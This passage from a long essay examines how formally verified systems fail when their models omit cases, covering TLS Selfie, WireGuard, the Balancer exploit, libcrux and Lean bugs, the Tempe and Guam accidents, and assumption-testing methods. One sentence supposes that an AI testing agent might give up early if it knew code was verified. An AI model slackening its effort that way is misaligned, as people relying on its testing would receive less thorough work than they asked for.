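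*Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* traces the gap to proofs that ignored keys agreed outside the protocol. A UMBC talk on this work, *Searching for Selfie Attack in TLS 1.3 with CPSA*, adds that earlier researchers had concentrated on known attacks. None of their analyses included a client that uses such a key to talk to itself for a whole session. A model can omit this case without explicitly forbidding it if everyone who reads "client" and "server" pictures two machines.

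The omission is easy to see afterwards. In *selfie attack* (Perrin, 2019), a message to a mailing list about the Noise family of protocols, Trevor Perrin called the problem "obvious in a sense" but thought that designers might overlook it. Another developer replied in the same thread that they had realised their own design had the flaw as soon as they saw people discussing the attack on Twitter. The maintainers of TLS later worked out a method for deriving separate keys from a shared one, with an appendix on preventing Selfie.

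Sometimes the proof covers a different protocol from the one deployed. In 2018, Dowling and Paterson analysed WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, but added a message to it so that they could apply standard proof techniques. Murray and van Oorschot point out that nobody had implemented the modified protocol and that the proof doesn't settle whether the original is secure. They call such a proof a "dangling proof", a term they borrow from Virgil Gligor.

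A proof can also stop applying when the protocol changes. In the traditional TLS key exchange, each side combines its own secret with a public value from the other, and both get the same key because (g^a)^b = (g^b)^a. The internet draft *Potential Risks of Standalone ML-KEM* (2026) argues that existing proofs of TLS in the tool ProVerif depend on this symmetry. ML-KEM, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers, lacks it because one side generates a secret and sends it in encrypted form to the other. The draft therefore calls for a new proof if TLS is to use ML-KEM alone. That combination may still be secure, but the old proofs don't cover it.

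### Correct totals and a wrong rounding

The largest known loss from such a gap was financial and occurred in Balancer, a set of programs on several blockchains that let people exchange digital tokens from shared pools. Anyone who contributes to a pool receives *pool tokens*, which represent a share of its assets. On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited an error in version 2 of these programs and in copies made by other projects. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses at over $125 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

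The security company Certora had verified the affected type of pool three years earlier. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) reported that the programs were correct "with respect to the formal rules" that its own team and Balancer's had written. After the theft, Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) listed two of the properties it had proved:

- The users' pool tokens never add up to more than the pool's recorded total.
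- Nobody can create new pool tokens without adding assets to the pool.

Neither property restricts how the program rounds numbers in a single trade. When a trader asked for a certain amount, the program converted it to a common unit, rounded it down and worked out the price of the rounded amount. If the exact amount was 1,000,000.9 units, the trader paid for 1,000,000 and got less than a millionth of the purchase free, but if it was 9.9 units, the trader paid for 9 and got 9% free. According to a comment in the code, the impact of this rounding was "expected to be minimal". This assumption about how people would use the pool was true of ordinary trades, but an attacker could make the error large by temporarily emptying most of a pool.

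Certora has since identified two properties that would have exposed the mistake. One is that exchanging one token for another and back never yields a profit, and the other is that no user's action lowers the value of a pool token. So the main fault lay in the specification. The model may also have contributed, because Certora had replaced the pool's arithmetic with simpler functions. Certora now says this simplification made the proofs easier but can hide small rounding errors that accumulate.

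Trail of Bits had come close to finding the error. Its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) describes an October 2021 review in which the company reported the same rounding problem in a related type of pool. It couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the problem, so it recorded the severity as undetermined. In September 2022, the company reviewed the pools that attackers later robbed, but the mathematics library was outside the agreed scope.

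For version 3, Certora proved the round-trip property only for simplified pools, because the complete program was too complicated for its prover. Balancer also simplified the design and specified a rounding direction for every calculation.

### Verified cryptography with unverified edges

Cryspen has verified many core modules of its cryptographic library, Libcrux. In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that Libcrux produced different keys from the same starting value on two computers. Some ARM processors lack an instruction that the library uses to compute SHA-3, a standard digital fingerprint. On those processors, the library used unverified substitute code, which passed the wrong arguments. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) lists wrong fingerprints, wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures among the results.

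In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, accepts responsibility for the bug. He had tested the code on newer ARM machines, which never run the substitute. His tests had the same weakness as an environment model that includes too little, because they left out machines that the library's users had.

Bhargavan compares this with HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. It consists of 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting C code. In nine years, its developers twice had to correct a specification. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C code, for example in how it handled byte order on unusual platforms. Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux.

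Immediately afterwards, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) gave a rival account, describing two errors in the library's specification of ML-KEM and one in a proof. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to save space and later expands them, and expanding zero should give zero. In the specification, expanding a one-bit zero gave 832, because somebody had copied a rounding constant from the function for shortening. The program itself was correct, so a proof that it met this specification could not have succeeded, but the build system was set to accept that proof without checking it.

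The error in the proof was more basic. A lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit in one bit. The documentation listed the file as fully verified, but the default settings skipped its proofs because they were slow. The problem was a false lemma that no checker had examined, rather than a valid proof about a wrong model, so the usual advice to concentrate on the assumptions would have missed it.

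*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. In one of the nine, versions for different processors handled byte order differently, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a message counter in hpke-rs that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and then reused old values. The encryption's proof assumes that no value repeats, the same assumption that failed in WPA2.

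Nadim Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which is in open dispute with Cryspen and accuses Cryspen of closing Symbolic Software's proposed fixes and then adopting them. But Symbolic Software publishes the faulty lines of code, so readers can check the errors themselves. Its paper *The Verification Facade* (2026) had raised the count to sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects by April. Bhargavan stresses that libcrux is still a pre-release and that its documentation records which modules Cryspen has verified. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. Libcrux and Amazon's library differed in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they reran the proofs automatically after every change.

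### Programs verified in Lean

The two bugs in a Lean program mentioned at the beginning were found in an experiment that was otherwise a success for verification. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression program, and had proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any data smaller than one gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing the code with a Claude agent, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran more than 105 million tests and found no memory errors in the verified code.

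The memory error it did find was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. On a 64-bit computer, this sum wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program may then write far more data than fits in that space.

The other bug was in the archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could give the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The decompression theorem wouldn't have protected against hostile files anyway, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, which is a tacit assumption about who writes the files.

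Lean's tools have failed as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short bogus proof of a theorem whose genuine formalization took Anthropic 13 million lines. All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had a bug that made the proof look as if Lean had checked it. Like the two flaws from July 2026, this bug required a fix to Lean and did not involve any model of the world.

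### The cases side by side

| System | What the proof covered | What it left out | How the gap came to light | Harm | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapar | Causal consistency | Packets that arrive twice | Researchers' review and tests | None, a prototype | Environment model or shim |
| IronFleet | Agreement between copies of a service | Requests carried out twice | Researchers changed the code and repeated the proof | None, a prototype | Specification, though its developers disagree |
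| Remote Agent | Part of the plan executive | The part that deadlocked | Deadlock in flight | Interrupted experiment | Unverified code |
| seL4 | Information flow between partitions | A piece of processor state | Anna Lyons found it within a month | None reported | Environment model |
| Programs exposed to Spectre | Changes a program makes to the cache | Reads based on a guess | Security research | Possible leaks on many processors | Environment model |
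| WPA2 | Secrecy of the key, and the encryption separately | Installing the same key twice | Security research | Most devices vulnerable | Specification of the handshake |
| SSH | Encryption of whole messages | Messages in fragments | Security research | None reported | Environment model |
| TLS 1.3 with shared keys | Authentication of two parties | A machine talking to itself | Security research | None reported | Environment model |
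| Balancer | Totals of tokens and assets | Rounding in single trades | Theft | Over $125 million | Specification, perhaps also simplified arithmetic |
| libcrux on some ARM processors | Core modules | Substitute for a missing instruction | A user compared two machines | Wrong keys and signatures | Unverified code |
| lean-zip | Decompression reverses compression | Archive reader and Lean's runtime | Tests run by an AI agent | None reported | Unverified code |

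The omissions differ in kind. Some models left out an event, such as a second copy of a packet. The seL4 model left out part of the machine's state, the TLS analyses the case of one machine holding two roles, and the WPA2 proofs the connection between two components. A longer list of possible events would have helped with only some of these omissions.

The table does not show how common each kind of modeling error is, because people published these cases only because something went wrong. A model that includes too little is far more likely to lead to a published case than one that includes too much. If a model includes too much, the proof fails or the engineers choose a more cautious design, and nobody outside the project hears of it.

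Impossible behaviours in an environment model tend to show up as false alarms in working notes rather than as deployment failures. *VSpector* (2026) describes a tool that compares processor designs with their written specifications. The tool reported 1,083 possible violations in two processors. An audit removed 866 of them, and 148 of the remaining 217 were genuine, caused by 73 distinct bugs. Fifteen violations existed in the source code but couldn't occur in practice, mostly because they needed a combination of settings that the design doesn't support.

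A fault that blocks too much can be just as hard to notice. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) presents a system with machine-checked rules for what AI programs may do. In its 188th random test, the running system rejected a command that the specification allowed, because two parts of the program used different names for the same permission. A mismatch that let a forbidden command through could have caused an incident, but with this one, a user might only have wondered why the command didn't work.

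Researchers found most of the gaps in the table by looking for them. Only Remote Agent, Balancer and libcrux visibly malfunctioned in use. The other cases show that a failure was possible, but they give little evidence of how often such failures happen or how much damage they do.

These cases do not show that verified systems are less reliable than unverified ones. Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports for four mature distributed systems without proofs. They found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system, but none in the three verified systems. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger, have many more users and were searched for bugs in a different way.

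Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, allow a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of tests on eleven compilers and, according to Fonseca and colleagues, found more than 325 bugs. CompCert, a verified compiler, had eleven of these bugs, compared with an average of about 30 per compiler. The programmer who tested lean-zip says CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end and its verified optimisation passes had none.

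There is also a bias in favour of verified systems. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2021) surveyed 32 verified systems in use. For the proprietary ones, they often had to rely on documents from the developers or interviews with them. Developers also influence which failures become public. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen fixed the ARM bug without announcing it, and the only security advisory came from an outsider, Joe Birr-Pixton. In the security policy of *libcrux 0.0.4*, Cryspen now promises an advisory for every release that fixes bugs, starting in February 2026, so libcrux may come to look worse than libraries whose developers publish no advisories.

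## When has too much caution caused harm?

An environment model that includes too much rarely leads to a published failure, but it can make people less safe. It can make a specification unrealizable, which leaves engineers with no verified controller, or it can cause a robot to freeze in a crowd. It can also produce a safeguard that intervenes so often that somebody delays it or switches it off. A proof about a shield holds only if operators leave the shield running.

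Two accidents involved safeguards that people had weakened in this way. The safeguards were warning or braking systems that nobody had formally verified, so the accidents bear on verified systems only by analogy. A false alarm resembles a needlessly blocked action because in both cases the system treats a harmless situation as dangerous. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both accidents, and in its reports it distinguished the probable cause from contributing factors.

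### One second without emergency braking in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system, with a human operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before.

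The system then held back emergency braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay for any emergency that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very sudden change in braking. During the delay, the system checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. But the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. By then hard braking couldn't, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

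The car covered about 61 of the last 73 feet during that one-second delay. By a rough calculation from NTSB's figures, braking at a constant 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency would have slowed the car to about 17 mph by the point of impact. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase. With that limit included, the calculation gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have helped only a little.

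The system had also recognised the emergency late because its model could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It switched between classifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each switch it ignored the record of her earlier movement. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block. The underinclusive model used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds, and the precaution against false alarms used up most of the rest.

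The Volvo's own emergency braking was off too, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. False alarms were not the reason. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It named several contributing factors:

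- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against complacency, all of which NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture
- the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing

Neither category names the one-second delay. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system. But it criticised combining the delay with a rule against emergency braking that could only make a crash less severe, and found that the design made testing on public roads riskier.

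Uber later changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also had its software consider that pedestrians might be crossing mid-block, kept an object's movement history when its classification changed, and gradually removed the delay.

### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill about 3 miles from the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's radar had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which uses a map of the terrain to alert controllers when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. The system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles when the Federal Aviation Administration installed it in 1990.

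The FAA later changed the software to suppress all alerts within 54 nautical miles. From February 1995, the system worked only in a ring one mile wide at the outer edge, less than 4% of the original area and far from the runway. The *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes this as an intentional change to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), FAA representatives said they had meant it to be temporary, but it was still in place two and a half years later. FAA inspectors noted the change in July 1995 as a point of information requiring no action, and their April 1997 report didn't mention it.

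Investigators simulated the flight with the original settings and found that the system would have alerted a controller about 64 seconds before impact. That controller would have had to call the airport tower, which would then have had to warn the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time to relay the warning and for the crew to avoid the hill.

That conclusion depends on several people responding promptly. The controller had stopped following the flight and missed a visual alert that a second radar system displayed 6 seconds before the crash. The crew also had warnings from the aircraft's ground-proximity system, which called out "minimums" 12 seconds before impact. When it then warned that the aircraft was descending too fast, the first officer replied, "sink rate okay". The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the captain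 had abandoned the landing at the "minimums" callout. But an audible alert a minute before impact would have given the controller and crew much more time.

NTSB named the crew's errors as the probable cause. The captain had not adequately briefed the crew on the approach or flown it correctly, and the first officer and flight engineer had not effectively monitored him. The captain's fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training contributed to those errors. NTSB also found that the FAA contributed to the accident by suppressing the altitude alerts and managing the warning system poorly. It therefore linked the precaution against false alarms more firmly to this accident than to the Tempe crash.

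The FAA adjusted the system's settings to reduce false alerts and restored the full system 17 days after the accident. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have received about 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash. A controller who had learned that such alarms were almost always false might have been slow to act on a real one, so leaving the system on might not have been enough. The FAA could have adjusted the settings earlier instead of suppressing nearly every alert.

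### What seL4's proof asks of its users

Proofs can also restrict how people use a verified system. The information-flow theorem for the seL4 kernel requires users to disable device interrupts, the signals that tell a processor that a device needs attention. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues explain in *seL4* that device drivers must then *poll*, or repeatedly check whether anything has happened. The theorem also rules out direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the team worked, list a third restriction, that nobody may reconfigure the communication channels between partitions.

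Polling can make a system respond more slowly. For the proof, the team added a scheduler that gives each partition a fixed turn on the processor. Suppose four partitions take turns of 10 ms each. If a sensor detects an obstacle just after its driver's turn ends, the driver can't read the signal for another 30 ms. A car at 20 m/s travels 60 cm in that time. This delay may be acceptable, but the designers have to allow for it in the proof of the car's braking.

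Murray and colleagues reply that polling is typical of kernels built to isolate programs from one another, and that commercial kernels of this type also forbid direct memory access. The restrictions also fit their threat model, in which every program running after startup is malicious and all of them work together to leak information. If that threat is realistic, disabling interrupts closes a real channel for leaking information.

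For other users, the same model includes too much. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, a secure user interface whose components all come from trusted authors. Its designers want to prevent unintentional leaks and have little reason to worry that a component will deliberately send signals through interrupts. But they still have to disable interrupts to use the existing theorem.

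The new scheduler may also have created a way to leak information. It prevents one partition's activity from influencing which partition runs next. But if a program requests a kernel service just before its turn ends, the kernel may run past the end of the turn, so the next partition starts late. A program in that partition could measure the delay and infer something about the previous partition. The proof doesn't cover timing, so it remains valid. Murray and colleagues describe a fix, refusing kernel services near the end of each turn, but it would give every program less time to use them.

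### The extra message in the WireGuard proof

Dowling and Paterson added a message to WireGuard so that they could prove the protocol secure. The original protocol sets up a connection with two messages, one in each direction. The side that started the connection then sends its first encrypted data, which also confirms to the other side that the setup succeeded. Without this confirmation, an attacker who had stolen a machine's long-term key could impersonate somebody else to that machine.

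The standard way to prove a key exchange secure is to show that an attacker can't tell the new key from a random one. But WireGuard encrypts its confirmation message with the new key, so an attacker who is shown either the real key or a random one can tell which it is by trying to decrypt the message. In *A Cryptographic Analysis of the WireGuard Protocol*, Dowling and Paterson (2018) therefore added a separate confirmation message, which let them analyse the key exchange on its own.

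Dowling and Paterson state that the confirmation message they add to WireGuard doesn't increase the total number of round trips the protocol needs. But Murray and van Oorschot argue that anyone who relies on their proof alone has to accept an extra message and loses the benefit of a one-round-trip key exchange. Donenfeld (2018), WireGuard's creator, welcomed the proof in *New Computational Proof Results of WireGuard Protocol from Dowling and Paterson* but wrote that the change "would not be feasible for real WireGuard". His objection is that the network can lose a special confirmation message, and both sides would then need extra code to handle the loss. In the existing design, any data message can serve as confirmation.

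WireGuard's users therefore never had the overhead of the extra message, and a proof didn't require it either. *A Mechanised Cryptographic Proof of the WireGuard Virtual Private Network Protocol* (Lipp, Blanchet and Bhargavan, 2019) analysed the protocol "as it is", including the data messages. It used a security definition that covers the key exchange and the data transfer together, so it didn't have to separate the two. This avoided an obstacle that the earlier method of proof had created.

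### Changes for the proof and changes that stop attacks

Murray and van Oorschot compare two sets of changes to a system, including both changes to its code and restrictions on its use. Set P contains all the changes that a proof requires, and set A contains all those needed to stop real attacks where the system is deployed. Ideally the two would be the same, and Murray and van Oorschot suspect that most researchers imagine they are.

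A change is worth its drawbacks when the proof requires it and it also stops a real attack. Disabling interrupts meets both conditions when a seL4 system runs programs from rival organisations. For the desktop compositor, it's probably required only by the proof, so it has drawbacks without stopping an attack. The extra WireGuard message also appears to be needed only for a proof, since Lipp and colleagues proved the protocol secure without it. Closing a timing channel stops attacks, but a proof that ignores timing doesn't require it. Murray and van Oorschot also identify changes required by a proof that introduce new weaknesses, and give seL4's scheduler as a possible example.

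Their comparison is a thought experiment, and they know of no method for measuring how much the two sets overlap. But it does show that users bear the harm when an assumption fails. Suppose someone had set up seL4 on an ARMv6 processor exactly as the theorem required, before Anna Lyons found the channel that the proof's model had missed. The drivers would have had to poll, and the channel would still have been open. Users would have had to work under all the restrictions without getting the isolation those restrictions were meant to provide.

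If P contains all of A and more, Murray and van Oorschot call the result "defensively conservative, but safe". It is safe only if people accept the additional restrictions. A customer who needs interrupts may choose a kernel with no proof, or may turn interrupts back on, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

### When a narrower safeguard is safer

A simple calculation shows how much disuse it takes to cancel the benefit of a broader safeguard. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a machine has a risk of 10 units a year without a safeguard. A broad safeguard reduces this to 1 unit but often intervenes unnecessarily. A narrow one misses some dangers and reduces the risk only to 3 units, but operators always leave it on. If operators switch the broad one off for a fraction f of the time, and the danger is the same at all times, the risk with the broad safeguard is

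1 × (1 − f) + 10 × f = 1 + 9f.

This equals 3 when f is 2/9, or about 22%. Despite the interruptions, the broad safeguard is safer than the narrow one until f passes that point.

The break-even point falls if the broad safeguard's unnecessary interventions are themselves dangerous, as Uber feared violent braking would be. If they add 1 unit of risk while the safeguard is on, its risk becomes 2 + 8f, and the break-even point is 12.5%. Operators may also switch off the narrow safeguard. If they do so 10% of the time, its risk rises to 3.7 units, and the broad safeguard in the original example remains better until operators switch it off 30% of the time.

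The remaining risk also depends on when they switch it off. Suppose half of the machine's risk arises during a tenth of its operating time, and the unnecessary alarms occur then too. If operators switch the broad safeguard off only during that tenth, they leave 5 units of risk unprotected and still reduce the other half to 0.5 units, for a total of 5.5. The broad safeguard is then much worse than the narrow one, even though it is on 90% of the time. The Guam system had a similar problem, because the FAA suppressed its alerts around the airport, where aircraft have to fly low.

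### How often people switch safeguards off

To apply this calculation to a real system, engineers would need to know how often people ignore or disable cautious safeguards. The two accident reports give little of that evidence. The Guam case shows how long one overcautious system stayed suppressed, but Volvo's emergency braking was off for technical reasons.

NTSB also found that, while the SUV was moving on public roads, the Uber operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. That is more than 22%, but it doesn't measure disuse of an overcautious safeguard, because she was supposed to be the safeguard. NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. People can become complacent because a system rarely needs their help, whereas they learn from false alarms that its warnings are usually wrong.

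We can't estimate a general rate from these two accidents, because the NTSB investigated the sites only after people had died there. A useful estimate would need records from many similar sites, including some where operators tolerated the alarms and some where they switched them off without an accident. For a verified shield, engineers could collect such records by logging each time someone disabled it, how long it stayed off, and what the machine was doing at the time.

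## How can hidden assumptions be found and tested?

A proof about a shield depends on the unstated assumption that nobody switches the shield off. Engineers can test that assumption against a log, but only after somebody has thought of it. In *Reasoning about the Robustness of Protocols*, Kang (2023) asks how engineers know what they are assuming and what happens if an assumption turns out to be wrong. Both questions apply to any such proof.

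An audit can look for hidden assumptions and test them in five steps. Engineers sort the known assumptions, check that these don't contradict one another, calculate how far the environment can deviate before the proof fails, test the code around the proof, and compare the model with the real environment.

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 1.5 m/s along a 10 m aisle and brakes at 1 m/s², so it takes 1.5 s and 1.1 m to stop. It must be standing still before anyone can touch it. If people walk at up to 2 m/s, somebody can come 3 m closer while the robot brakes, so it needs 4.1 m of clearance. For a robot speed v, a braking rate a and a walking speed u, the clearance is

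v²/(2a) + uv/a.

If the model includes people sprinting at 8 m/s, the clearance rises to 13.1 m. A robot with only one speed can then never move while anyone else is in the aisle. But if the model limits people to 2 m/s and someone runs at 8 m/s, the robot starts braking when the runner is 4.1 m away. They meet 0.44 s later, with the robot still moving at about 1.1 m/s.

### Sorting the assumptions

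The engineers can sort their list into the three groups that Murray and van Oorschot distinguish: conditions the operator can enforce, expectations about attackers, and hypotheses about the domain. Listing expectations about attackers separately helps expose a moral hazard, since a team can make a proof succeed just by assuming a weaker attacker.

For the robot, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Kind | What would support it |
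|---|---|---|
| The robot never exceeds 1.5 m/s | Enforceable | A speed limiter |
| Nobody enters the aisle within 4.1 m of the robot | Enforceable | Gates that lock as the robot approaches |
| Nobody feeds the scanner false readings | Attacker | A review of who can reach the scanner and its network |
| The brakes achieve at least 1 m/s² | Domain | Brake tests with the heaviest load on the worst floor |
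| People move at 2 m/s or less | Domain | Recordings of people in the aisle |
| The scanner detects everyone within 4.1 m | Domain | Tests with people who crouch or stand behind boxes |
| The robot brakes as soon as it detects somebody | Domain | Measurements of the delay |

The last assumption was unstated in the calculation above, because the formula has no term for a delay. If the robot takes half a second to start braking, it and the person come another 1.75 m closer, and the required clearance rises to 5.9 m. Engineers can look for such omissions by listing the events in order (the scanner detects a person, the computer decides, the brakes engage) and checking that the formula accounts for each one.

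Sorting assumptions doesn't reveal the ones nobody has noticed, and even published assumptions take time to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading verification researcher, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. They add that few people outside certification laboratories have an incentive to track and check assumptions.

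### Trying to prove something false

Engineers can test whether their assumptions are consistent by trying to prove a statement they know is false. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions may contradict one another, as the speed limit and the old timetable did at the level crossing. The checker may also be wrong, as it was with the bogus proof Trail of Bits presented, so it makes sense to run the proof through a second checker before searching for a contradiction.

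When engineers test assumptions by trying to prove a false statement from them, the choice of statement matters. Suppose one engineer assumes that nobody in the warehouse exceeds 2 m/s. Another, working from a productivity target, assumes that anyone who walks the length of the aisle does so in 4 s, which requires 2.5 m/s. A prover can't derive 1 = 0 from these assumptions, because a model in which everybody stands still satisfies both. But it can prove that nobody ever walks the length of the aisle. The engineers know this is false, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

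*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) describes a way to find controllers that make their own assumptions false. Given a GR(1) specification, the tool adds an impossible goal, that "false" must become true again and again, and computes the positions from which a controller can still win. From these positions, a controller can win only by forcing the environment to break an assumption.

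In one of Ehlers and Raman's examples, two robots share a grid. The specification assumes that if the robots are next to each other and the controlled robot stays still, the other will eventually move away. The test showed that the controlled robot could trap the other one in the top row, where it could not satisfy this assumption. Ehlers and Raman then changed the assumption so that the other robot did not have to move when it was in the top row. A controller still existed, but it could no longer force a violation of the assumption from any position.

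They also look for superfluous assumptions. The simplest way is to remove an assumption and see whether a controller still exists, but an assumption can be useful even if a controller exists without it. Their tool therefore checks whether the assumption does any of the following:

- makes a controller possible
- lets the controller win from more positions
- shortens the wait for a goal from some position
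- shortens that wait from a position that a synthesized controller can actually reach

In another example, a robot moves between two corners of a building with two doors, and the specification assumes that each door keeps opening from time to time. The assumption about the upper door made no difference to any controller the synthesis program would produce. The engineer may have forgotten to include a task that needs the door. If not, the engineer can drop the assumption and no longer needs evidence for it.

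Neither test shows whether an assumption is true. The assumption "nobody exceeds 2 m/s" is consistent with the rest of the robot's model and necessary for the proof, but one person running makes it false. Ehlers and Raman also point out that their reports can't detect an engineer's misunderstanding of what the system is for.

### How far the environment may deviate

For the robot, the formula gives the tolerance for error in each assumption. Suppose the engineers allow 5 m of clearance instead of 4.1 m. The robot is then safe if people walk at up to 2.58 m/s, or if its brakes are as weak as 0.83 m/s², provided the other value is as modelled. But if people walk at 2.3 m/s and the brakes manage only 0.9 m/s², the robot needs 5.1 m, even though each value is within its own limit. Checking each assumption separately can therefore make an unsafe robot look safe.

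In software, a deviation from the assumed environment is often an extra event rather than a larger number. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) model the environment as a set of states connected by arrows, which represent actions. They look for the largest sets of arrows they can add while the system stays safe, and these sets form the system's safe envelope. There may be several such sets, because two deviations can be harmless separately but dangerous together, such as people moving faster and brakes being weaker than assumed.

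The main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with a design flaw that caused overdoses, several of them fatal. A nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. The X-ray beam is so strong that a part called the flattener must be in place before it fires. The machine passes an ordinary safety check that assumes the nurse always follows these steps. So does the older Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks to prevent the beam from firing too early.

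The two machines have different envelopes. If the nurse types "e" by mistake, goes back with the arrow key and types "x", the Therac-20 is still safe. On the Therac-25, after the same keystrokes, the nurse can fire the X-ray beam before the flattener has rotated into place. Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the software in their model to ignore all keys between the "beam ready" message and the end of the rotation, which gave the Therac-25 the same envelope as the Therac-20.

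Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, earlier defined robustness by whole sequences of actions instead of single transitions between states. Their method can list the sequences that are safe with a new design but not with the old one. In their model of a similar machine, the list for a redesign included a sequence in which the operator selects X-rays by mistake, changes to electrons and fires. A designer can therefore confirm that a redesign makes a particular mistake safe, even if other mistakes are still dangerous.

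Meira-Góes and colleagues also analysed a pump that lets patients give themselves pain medicine. It was safe if the nurse followed the normal steps, and it remained safe under four additional actions, such as changing the settings before starting treatment. It was unsafe if someone unplugged it during treatment, because the battery could then run out and leave the dose unmonitored. For a voting machine, the envelope excluded any voter who enters a password but leaves before confirming the vote, because a corrupt official could then go back and change the choice, as happened in a US election.

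The tool took less than five seconds on each of these examples, but their environments had at most 11 states, and the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the size of the model. The tool also handles only safety properties, and it adds arrows only between existing states. It could identify unplugging as a danger because the pump's model already had an action for it, but it couldn't have found the piece of processor state missing from seL4's model.

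Learned controllers are harder to analyse. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, consider it intractable to calculate exactly how much deviation these controllers can tolerate, so they search for the smallest change that makes a controller fail in simulation. One search tries changes to the simulated system, such as a car that responds more strongly to steering, and a second looks for the worst run under each change.

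With 10,000 simulations per run, this method found failures in all six systems that Zhang and colleagues tested. With the same number of simulations, existing tools found none in a lunar-lander task and couldn't represent the necessary changes in another system. The smallest change the method found that made the lander fail was 0.020 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.256 for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Each failure shows that the controller can't handle that change in the simulator. But the search can miss smaller dangerous changes, and it varies only the quantities that the engineers chose.

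An unexpectedly large tolerance for glitches can also reveal a mistake in the specification. Ehlers and Raman describe a delivery robot whose position occasionally changes in a way it didn't command. Its goal is one cell away from an obstacle, so they expected it to tolerate one such glitch, but their tool reported that it could tolerate five. The specification required a delivery only after the robot had signalled that it was ready, but didn't require the signal, so the robot could meet the specification without delivering anything. Once they required the signal, the tolerance fell to one.

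### Testing the code around the proof

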